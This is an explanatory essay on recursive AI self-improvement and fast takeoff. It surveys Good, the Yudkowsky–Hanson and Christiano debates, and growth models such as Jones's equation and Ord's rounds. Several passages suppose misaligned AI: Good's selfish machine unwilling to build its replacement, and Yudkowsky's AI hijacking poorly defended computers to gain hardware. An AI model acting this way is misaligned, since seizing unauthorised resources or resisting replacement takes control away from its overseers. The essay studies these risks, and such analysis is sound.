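# Fast takeoff of a self-improving AI: how quickly it could happen, why caution is hard, and the risk of human extinction

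## What is a self-improving AI, and what counts as a fast takeoff?

A self-improving AI is an AI system that helps to make better AI systems, which then help to make better ones still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. A weak form is already routine. The companies with the most capable AI systems use them to write code, run experiments and prepare training material for the next generation. Since the 1960s some scientists have thought that a stronger form could leave human intelligence far behind, and some later ones have thought that this could happen within months or even days, which would be a fast takeoff. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, expect that very rapid progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades.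 They also name human extinction as the extreme end of what could go wrong.

### Good's argument

Most accounts begin with I. J. Good, a mathematician who was chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War. The argument that Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put forward takes only a few lines, and one can lay it out like this:

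Premise 1: People can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

Premise 2: Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.

Premise 3: The step repeats. Each machine can design a better one, which is in turn a better designer.

Conclusion: An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

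Good stated the second premise outright. He mostly assumed the first, though he did guess that the machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", as today's models do. The third premise is only implicit in his text, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, yet the argument depends on it most. A better designer need not produce an equally large improvement each time. If the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 points, the second by 5, the third by 2.5 and so on, halving each time, the machines keep improving forever but never gain more than 20 points in total.

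So the argument gives a direction but no pace or stopping point. Three years earlier, in an endnote to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He expected medicine to make giant strides every month and guessed that all this would happen in 1978, but he did not estimate how long one machine would need to design the next. He granted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it had none. An editor of the volume added a more cautious note in brackets, saying that some scientific problems might remain unsolved for a very long time even with a very good artificial intelligence.

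Good also saw that the machine might not cooperate. In 1962 he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In 1965 he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Shorter quotations leave out this condition, but a book passage on the reading site Bookmate includes it.

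### How developers make a frontier model

Good could only guess at the engineering. Frontier developers, the companies or state projects whose AI systems are among the most capable, now follow a fairly settled routine to build them.

Developing a new AI model begins with ideas for changing the neural network's design, the training data or the training method. Researchers test these ideas in small experiments, because testing each one at full size would cost far too much, and extrapolate the results to a large model. The ideas that do well in these tests are used in pretraining, in which a very large network learns to predict text. The training program repeatedly makes small changes to the network's billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. A training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

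Post-training then turns the text predictor into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The tasks come in packages that developers call environments. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border company buyout, for which an expert in the trade would supply a simulated data room, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Developers buy thousands of such environments. Staff then test the finished model for abilities and dangers, and often use it inside the company before releasing it to the public. This internal use matters most for self-improvement, because it is when the company starts using the new model in research on the next one.

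An AI can help with every step of AI research, though not equally well. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. It ranks research tasks roughly by how hard each looks to automate, with engineering at the easy end, then running experiments and having ideas, and strategy at the hard end. For the easier tasks, an AI writes code for experiments, monitors runs for crashes, looks for bugs and finds ways to make training cheaper. It can also filter training data and grade answers in post-training. One employee of a frontier developer told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

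The upper rungs are less automated. According to the *Technical primer* from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2026 AI systems proposed and tested their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Automating all of AI research would mean automating those judgements too. Toner and colleagues add that there may be little data on the top rungs until shortly before full automation, which would limit early warning.

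### Three loops

How soon an improvement feeds back into research depends on what the AI improves.

The quickest loop changes the software around the model. A language model only produces text, so to work as an agent it needs a program that gives it tools, instructions and a way to keep notes. An AI can rewrite that program. In July 2026 the start-up Weco presented AIDE², a system that does this. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, reports that one agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and that the result beat a version human engineers had tuned for two years. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on applying the same approach to safety, explains that each rewrite that passed became the agent to edit in the next round. A round takes about as long as editing a program and running the tests. But the model itself doesn't change, which probably limits how much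 such rewriting can achieve.

A slower loop changes the model itself. A round can take months if it includes a new pretraining run. Developers can shorten rounds by repeatedly improving the same model in post-training, or by finding training methods that reach a given ability with less work. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much either approach can help.

The slowest loop runs through chips. Google has already used an AI system named AlphaChip to lay out its own AI processors, as the forum post *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* mentions. But a better layout doesn't speed up research until the chips have been made and installed, which typically takes years. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides this loop into better chip technology and greater chip production, and predicts that production will be slowest because it requires new factories. It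 treats the training of new models as part of a single software loop.

"Software" is commonly used in that broader sense, for everything a developer can improve on a roughly fixed stock of chips, including algorithms, data and methods. In current usage, an intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. A software-driven intelligence explosion is one that doesn't require better chips or more of them. Chan and colleagues focus on this case because AI systems are rapidly getting better at the kind of research that produces software advances, and because a developer can put an improved system back to work almost at once.

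The same group estimates that if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, one frontier developer would have enough computing power to run copies equivalent to at least millions of top researchers. Frontier developers now employ thousands. The estimate doesn't show how much faster research would go, since researchers get in each other's way and experiments also need computing power, but it explains why people who study the subject look first at software.

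### Degrees of self-improvement

Plenty of software improves without recursion. A shopping site's recommendation system, for example, updates itself daily from customers' clicks but never gets better at updating itself. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes improvement as recursive when the product of one round raises the productivity of the next. A coding agent that fixes more bugs has improved, but its improvement becomes recursive when it rewrites its own tools and so makes the next rewrite more efficient.

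The "self" in "self-improving AI" can be more than a single program editing its own files. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process as a whole acts on itself. That process can run through a company full of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres, provided that the output of each cycle adds to the capacity for the next.

RSI is therefore a matter of degree. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey, recounts the stages described by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Before 2023, people wrote all the code. Then chatbots assisted them, followed by coding agents that worked alone and later delegated work to other agents. At the far end of the range is full RSI, in which agents would design and train their successors without human involvement.

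Writers disagree on how much of this range the term "RSI" should cover. Ord applies it to everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases in which the gains soon taper off. AISI uses it only for full automation. RSI began some years ago by Ord's definition but has not happened by AISI's, because people still choose what to work on. This causes confusion, since a headline announcing RSI could mean either.

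### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress, and it can happen without a fast takeoff. If automation made AI progress ten times as fast as it is now, a takeoff that would take five years at today's pace would last six months, which is fast. One that would take thirty years at today's pace would last three years, which is slow even though the acceleration is the same.

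The start and end points of a takeoff are also unclear. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and computer hacking long before they do so in general. Anyone timing a takeoff therefore has to decide which abilities mark its start.

Disputes about takeoff often conflate when it starts, how fast it goes and how far it goes. On when it starts, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes that progress begins to amplify itself once each gain in research ability yields enough further progress to outweigh the rising difficulty of the work. Because that threshold is not a fixed level of intelligence, a developer with a huge number of middling AI researchers could conceivably cross it before one with a few brilliant ones.

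The speed of self-improvement depends on how much each round adds and how long each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time. How far the process goes is a separate question. Ord expects that something would eventually halt any explosive growth, but this might happen many orders of magnitude above the starting point. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research but its abilities still level off early. Participants in their workshop also disagreed about whether an AI that excelled at AI research would be good at much else without costly new data from other fields.

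When self-improvement starts, how fast it goes and how far it gets can combine in any way. It might start next year and stall, or start in 2045 and finish within a month. AI systems now write most of the code at leading companies, but this is mainly evidence about when self-improvement will start. It is weak evidence about speed and even weaker evidence about the ceiling.

### Alignment, and why speed worries people

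Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers intend, and also refers to the work of making it do so. A system that doesn't is misaligned. Alignment is difficult because developers do not write a model's aims into it directly. They reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, and they can observe behaviour more directly than aims. The website Keep the Future Human offers the comparison of an employee who follows orders perfectly but has no commitment to the organisation's mission. Such an employee may be hard to tell from a committed one until the orders run out or the supervisor leaves. Some participants at Toner and colleagues' workshop thought that unwanted aims might emerge by accident in training, or that malicious actors might cultivate them on purpose. In a self-improving loop, misalignment could spread because a misaligned system would be helping to build the next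 one.

The worry about a fast takeoff rests on three claims. The first is that the loop could run very fast. Chan and colleagues think it could, but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and the 2025 workshop reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. The second is that going carefully is hard, because people need time to test a system and decide how to respond to the results, and a faster loop leaves less time for each generation. The third is that a less careful developer may overtake a careful one. Toner and colleagues expect competition to drive companies to automate their research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. The claims depend on one another to a fair extent, because a developer with decades to spare could test slowly, and one with no close rival could stop for a year.

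## Why did some expect a leap within days, and what did critics answer?

The idea that an AI's self-improvement could take only days comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He set it out in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Late that year, the economist Robin Hanson debated it with him in a long series of blog posts, which the institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a very sudden takeoff. Both men wrote before anything like today's AI models existed, so readers can now check some of their assumptions.

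### Yudkowsky's reactor

Yudkowsky argued that an AI that rewrote its own code would differ from everything that had improved before it, because it would be improving the process that produces the improvements. People have accumulated knowledge for thousands of years, but with much the same brains as 10,000 years ago. Natural selection has improved organisms, but the process of mutation and selection has hardly improved. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he called the key unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability an AI gains by using its ability to improve itself.

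His favourite illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up under a Chicago sports stadium in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached k = 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Each generation of neutrons lasted a tenth of a second on average, so doubling took about 1,200 generations. Fermi could control the reactor only because a small share of the neutrons came out some ten seconds late. Without those late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

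Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter draws two lessons from this. First, a tiny change, from 0.9994 to 1.0006, separates a reaction that dies out from one that keeps growing, so steady work on an AI could still end in a sudden leap. Second, the years physicists spent building the pile did not indicate how fast its reaction would grow.

The reactor shows that a threshold of this kind can exist, but not that AI has one, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he was not arguing by analogy. Growth in the example would also be much slower with a generation time closer to that of today's AI. If a round of self-improvement took three months, as a large training run can, then at k = 1.0006 the number of improvements per round would take nearly 300 years to double. A takeoff within days requires rounds that are very short and that each add a great deal, and Yudkowsky expected both.

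Hanson summarized Yudkowsky as expecting an AI to go from much stupider than people to much smarter in under a week. Yudkowsky answered that this was one possible course among several, though a major one, and in 2013 he allowed anything from seconds to years. He thought a gentle acceleration was unlikely. In the debate, he argued that a process of improvement that feeds back into itself should either stall or explode, because only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would keep it in between. That reasoning suits an AI working alone, but it seems much weaker where people share the work, as they still do at AI companies, because people can keep progress going while the AI's contribution grows gradually.

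### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns would be large was the human brain, which is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He saw no sign in the fossil record that each further gain had taken evolution ten times as long as the one before. Selection pressure had been fairly steady, yet humans went "from caves to skyscrapers".

He also argued from the brain's energy use, which is roughly 20% of the body's total. If extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy, evolution should have turned each improvement in the brain's design into a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained worthwhile. And if blind selection could produce the human brain, a designer that understood its own workings and got better at designing as it went ought to progress much faster.

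Yudkowsky himself saw one difficulty, which is that part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from people pooling knowledge through speech and writing, and a species may gain most of that benefit only once. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised another in a widely read essay, *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). Evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so their inability to do either is weak evidence of how hard it is to improve a mind. AI developers aim for useful abilities at every stage, so they should see usefulness rise more evenly.

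Experience with language models has also made Yudkowsky's argument somewhat weaker than it looked in 2013. He inferred from brain sizes that progress did not need exponential growth in hardware, but with a given training method, developers have had to multiply computing power repeatedly to get steady gains in prediction. The argument still has some force, because his inference concerned larger brains and better designs together, and developers have kept finding better designs too.

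### Spare computers

Yudkowsky's second reason for expecting a sudden jump was that the world already had a great deal of computing power an AI could acquire. In one of his 2008 posts, he imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It could then break into poorly defended computers across the internet or find a legal way to rent more. Even if ten thousand times the hardware made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on all the new machines. Hominid brains took five million years to grow a few-fold, but he suggested that an AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

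Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called this kind of surplus a "computing overhang". They supposed that chips would keep getting cheaper while the software for human-level AI remained out of reach. Whoever then developed the software could run huge numbers of copies at once.

Things have not happened in that order. Yudkowsky suspected that a desktop computer might be enough for a mind about as capable as a person's, but frontier developers fill data centres with specialised chips for months to train a single model. A company that already uses most of the chips it can get will not find 5,000 times as many in five minutes, and hijacked office computers on slow connections would be a poor substitute. There is now a different overhang, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and the chips that trained it can run many copies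 on the day it is finished. The number of AIs doing research could therefore jump overnight, perhaps to the millions that Chan and colleagues estimate, even without any gain in individual ability.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI, given the choice, to rewrite its software rather than wait for new chip factories, because small, frequent gains can compound to more than a large, slow one. In a 2013 report, he compared an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% an hour. Reinvested every hour, the second grows more than 6,000-fold over the year if the hourly gains continue. He accepted that changes to the code would eventually hit a ceiling, but thought the AI would be far beyond human ability by then.

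### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had co-edited the 2008 volume, put the question into one line in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that people or the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

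Suppose an AI has an ability of 100 points and does its own research, so that the yearly effort is always a tenth of its ability. It starts with 10 units of effort a year. If recalcitrance starts at 1, the AI begins by gaining 10 points a year. What happens next depends on how recalcitrance changes:

| Recalcitrance as the AI improves | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
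| Doubles whenever ability doubles | 110 | 150 | 190 |
| Stays at 1 | 110.5 | 165 | 246 |
| Halves whenever ability doubles | 111 | 200 | 1,000 |

In the bottom row, ability becomes infinite after ten years, which only means the assumption must fail before then. The rule for effort is the same in every row, and after a year the rows differ by about one point. Someone measuring progress at that point would have trouble telling a slow takeoff from an explosive one.

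The formula is nearly true by definition, since one can always choose a value for recalcitrance afterward that makes it fit. It can't be used to predict anything until someone can estimate recalcitrance in advance, which is the aim of later growth models. It does make clear where Yudkowsky and Hanson differed. Hanson thought that improvement took a lot of work and came in small pieces, and that most of the effort would come from outside any one AI.

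### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson thought past trends gave reason to watch for a change within the next century in which world economic growth would speed up a hundredfold or a thousandfold over several years. But he found it hard to believe that one small team's AI could cause such a change alone, doubling its ability in something like an hour.

Hanson offered the inventor Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help his team make better tools. By 1968 the team could show an audience the mouse, hypertext, email and video calls. If a small group with a long head start could achieve runaway self-improvement, Engelbart's team seemed a likely candidate. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that, besides a few key insights, most tools need thousands of small ones, which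 usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky called Engelbart "insufficiently recursive" because better tools had left the toolmakers' brains unchanged, whereas an AI could redesign its own mind. The distinction is fair, but it assumes that redesigning a mind brings large gains, which Hanson doubted. He came to think that the dispute was about the relative importance of an AI's architecture, meaning its few basic design choices, and its content, meaning its many small parts, such as facts and skills. If AIs improve mostly through content, developers can share it and none will get far ahead. One project could do so only if architecture mattered enormously and big insights came in rapid succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, but Hanson thought even that "nowhere near enough".

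The success of language models conflicts with some of what Hanson and Yudkowsky said. Hanson said that an AI would have to inherit much of what people had already learned, and pretraining on huge amounts of human writing does that. But he admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand, and he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Modern training is much closer to the approach he dismissed than to Cyc. Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc, but he was equally scornful of neural networks and thought that building AI without understanding intelligence would be slow and tedious. Developers have since built AI with neural networks that they understand rather poorly.

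Yudkowsky did better on whether AIs would specialize, since the leading models of 2026 are generalists. He took Hanson to expect many specialist AIs, none more capable overall than a person. He replied that an AI could hardly do human-like research in one field without also being able to learn many other jobs.

In the same 2008 posts, Yudkowsky listed some outcomes that would count against him. One was an AI that its makers pushed to average human ability through their own efforts and huge amounts of hardware, while it remained unable to redesign itself. He thought this unlikely but possible, and it reasonably describes the language models of the early 2020s. His analysis ruled out the next step, in which the makers push such an AI past the level of a very smart human and it keeps improving smoothly. By 2026 the best models surpass nearly everyone at many kinds of mathematics and programming,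 and people still direct the research that improves them. That looks like a miss for Yudkowsky, though not yet a clear one, because the models remain uneven and their growing part in AI research could still produce the jump he described.

According to AI Impacts, a research group, Hanson has said that examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. The obvious candidate is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It was a lumpy innovation, which supports Yudkowsky's view of the power of architecture. But Google published it, and within a few years every serious competitor was using it, which supports Hanson's view of how quickly such innovations spread.

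### One project or many

Yudkowsky argued that although knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the leading country doesn't pull further and further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy, he said, was growing faster than Australia's because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees fell behind hominids because they could not import the genes that were making hominids cleverer. The question for AI is whether projects could import each other's advances, as countries do, or would fall behind the leader, as chimpanzees did.

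In 2008 Yudkowsky leaned towards the view that AIs would be like separate species, unable to exchange what they had learned if their designs differed. He argued that the designs he saw at conferences had almost nothing in common. Hanson replied that visionaries like to start from scratch, while commercial developers try much harder to follow common standards and share components. Hanson's prediction has held up better. Frontier developers build on the same basic network design, hire one another's staff and can train one model on another's output. By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved a little, writing that the quick progress of open-source chess programs had made a shared takeoff seem less unthinkable, though he still expected a single winner.

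The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds a condition. Self-improvement would leave one AI in control of everything only if it were both rapid and the fastest way to make progress. If a project can advance faster by drawing on everyone else's discoveries, so can its rivals, and the leader's own self-improvement gives it little advantage.

Neither man foresaw how expensive the race would be. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* in which the disputed scenario begins with a single AI and a small team whose resources are "tiny on a global scale". A frontier developer in 2026 spends many billions of dollars, and only a handful of companies can afford to. Development therefore takes far more resources than a small team would have, but it is also much more concentrated than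 the economy-wide process Hanson had in mind.

With so few competitors, a modest lead could matter a good deal. Suppose one developer's AI makes its research ten times as fast, and its rival gets the same speed-up three months later. By then the leader has made thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap in ability is ten times as large, although the leader is still only three months ahead by the calendar. Leaks and copying would narrow the gap, as Hanson would point out, if they also sped up.

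### Christiano's slightly worse AI

Christiano focused on how smoothly ability would rise instead of who would lead, and gave a definition that people could test. In a slow takeoff, there will be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even this would feel extremely fast to anyone living through it. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which the world economy has never come near. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

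His main argument is that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make it first. A very capable AI should therefore exist before an incredibly capable one, and it would already have transformed the economy and warfare by the time the more capable one arrived.

Christiano's argument works only if an AI that is slightly worse in design is also only slightly less useful. Small differences in design can matter more than that. A reactor at k = 0.9994 is very slightly worse than Fermi's, but its reaction dies out. So far, though, language models have developed as Christiano expected, with each generation following one that was somewhat weaker and already useful enough to sell.

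Yudkowsky was unpersuaded by Christiano's essay when they discussed it in 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano). Christiano had written that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because weaker AI has a large effect before the strongest kind appears. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually place AI's large effects further from the present. Scott Alexander describes a deeper disagreement in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a hidden measure of ability that triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The hidden trend is smooth, but nobody knew beforehand which measure to watch.

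Yudkowsky also distrusted economic output as a measure of AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected regulation to limit the use of AI so much that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. Events since then give some support to this objection, because AI systems write most of the code at leading AI companies, yet world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. Christiano's forecast could still come true, but someone who waited for the growth figures before worrying might realize the danger very late.

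Smooth progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly lower than the last. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model the post discusses, assumed continuous progress and still estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would be significantly superhuman within another year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, likewise considers a century of technological progress in a few years. These timelines are much slower than Yudkowsky's most extreme scenarios, but Davidson's three years would leave a developer time for only about a dozen consecutive three-month training runs in which to notice and fix a problem.

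## Under what conditions does self-improvement speed up?

Bostrom's formula divides effort by recalcitrance, but it gives no rule for how recalcitrance changes as an AI improves. Most recent models take such a rule from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

We can use this equation to work out when a self-improving AI would speed up, but the answer depends on two numbers that nobody knows well.

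### The growth equation

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is research labour, counted in researchers. δ (delta) is a constant that sets the scale. The two uncertain numbers are λ (lambda) and β (beta).

λ describes how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many to double the pace, because people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.

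β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the last factor in the equation is A^0, which equals 1, so the team adds the same amount every year. Its percentage growth then halves each time A doubles.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ / A^β

More labour raises the growth rate. When β is above zero, a higher A lowers it, so growth slows if the team stays the same size. In Jones's account, technology could still grow at a steady rate because better technology supported a larger population, which included more researchers.

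### When AIs do the research

An AI developer doesn't have to wait for the population to grow. If AIs do all the research, the amount of labour is

L = C · A

where C is the computing power that the developer devotes to research. If A measures how efficiently the software runs, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C · A in place of L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

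and the growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β), as long as C stays fixed. If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress fades. If they are equal, A grows at a constant percentage rate.

Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. For example, if r is 1.39, a developer needs about 65% more labour to maintain the same growth rate after A doubles, because ideas are harder to find. But doubling A supplies 100% more labour, and the surplus speeds up growth. If r were 0.69, the developer would need about 170% more labour but would get only 100% more.

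The table shows how this affects the time each doubling takes. In every row, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and β is 1.01.

| λ | r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 4.5 months | 10.6 months | 25 months | 9.3 years |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 2 weeks | 1.4 years |

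Ord uses r in his paper for something else, the whole exponent 1+λ−β. His r is also above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so the threshold is the same, but the values generally differ. In the bottom row both are 1.39 because β is almost exactly 1.

The condition applies to full automation, and the feedback loop is much weaker before then. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and its AIs do the work of another 100. Doubling A raises the total from 1,100 to 1,200, an increase of 9%, far less than the 65% needed to keep up the pace. Even with r well above 1, the company could still depend on hiring people and buying chips to make progress.

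### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

The bottom row of the table comes from a worked example by Chan and colleagues. They assume that AIs do all the research and that neither computing power nor data limits it. Their values of λ and β are averages of estimates from the history of three fields of AI research. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months because software improvements have recently doubled training efficiency about that often.

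Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. After nine doublings, about 17 months have passed and A has risen 512-fold. Progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

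The value of 1.40 for λ looks odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if extra colleagues made everyone more productive. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, and so does Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Past growth rates mainly constrain the ratio of λ to β, so a smaller λ would normally come with a smaller β. It would therefore be wrong to lower λ to 1 and leave β at 1.01, which would put r just below 1 and imply no acceleration.

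The ratio r of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the growth rate would rise more slowly with A, and the tenfold pace would arrive after about 32 months instead of 17.

If the doublings kept getting shorter at the same rate, infinitely many of them would fit into about 19 months. Progress would go from ten times to a hundred times its original pace in roughly seven weeks, and soon afterwards A would be infinite. Any exponent above 1 makes A infinite in a finite time. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through the cases in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), and wrote that he was surprised when an exponent of 2 first gave him an infinity. He measured time in units of how long A would take to double at its starting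 speed. A becomes infinite after one unit with an exponent of 2, after two units with 1.5, and after ten with 1.1. The wait grows as the exponent approaches 1, and at exactly 1 A never becomes infinite.

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) compares it to the infinities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark the point where the theory stops applying. A growth model can likewise be a good guide up to some date and useless after it. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for ability that goes to infinity in finite time, which is much stricter than the usual meaning.

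In the 17-month example, the equation gives implausible results well before it reaches infinity. Every doubling from the third onward would take less time than a three-month training run, and the ninth would take about two weeks.

### Rounds and generation time

In the smooth equation, each small improvement feeds back into research immediately. Ord instead models separate rounds, in which an AI does research for a while and produces a better AI before the next round begins. He compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. A smooth curve is a good approximation when steps are that short, but it may not be when each one lasts months.

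If an AI improves itself in rounds of fixed length, its capability (A) may become enormous but is finite at any given date, however large the gains are and however fast they grow from one round to the next. If every round takes three months, for example, the AI can complete only four in a year, and each can add only a finite amount.

For A to become infinite by a definite date, the AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. By Ord's theorem, A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

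Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, but whether A becomes infinite depends far more on how quickly the rounds shorten than on how much each one adds. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A, then A grows from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and has 620 digits after the fourth round. Yet it is still finite at every date. If the rounds shorten very slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01, and add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to A, then A becomes infinite after about a hundred times the length of the first round.

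The classic example of rounds of improvement that keep getting shorter comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In Ord's simplified version, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the work. Then AIs running on those computers take over, and each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next one. The doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and the whole series takes four years. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since the designers only have to get faster, not smarter.

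*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) models a fixed yearly budget that buys AI researchers, who join the human ones. The rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the combined community. The cost of computing halves every four years with people alone, and in two years once there are as many AI researchers as human ones. If a year's budget would buy a whole second research community at the starting price, the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback between cheaper computing and more AI researchers.

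Solomonoff regarded the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down, but he still thought that a scientific community a hundred times the size of the human one was very likely within those eleven years. To illustrate this, he listed the advances of the previous century, from relativity and the aeroplane to lasers and large computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year. He argued in an afterthought that doubling the size of one large machine would more than double its output, because its parts would communicate much better than separate scientists can. If he was right, a λ above 1 may be less odd for AIs than for people.

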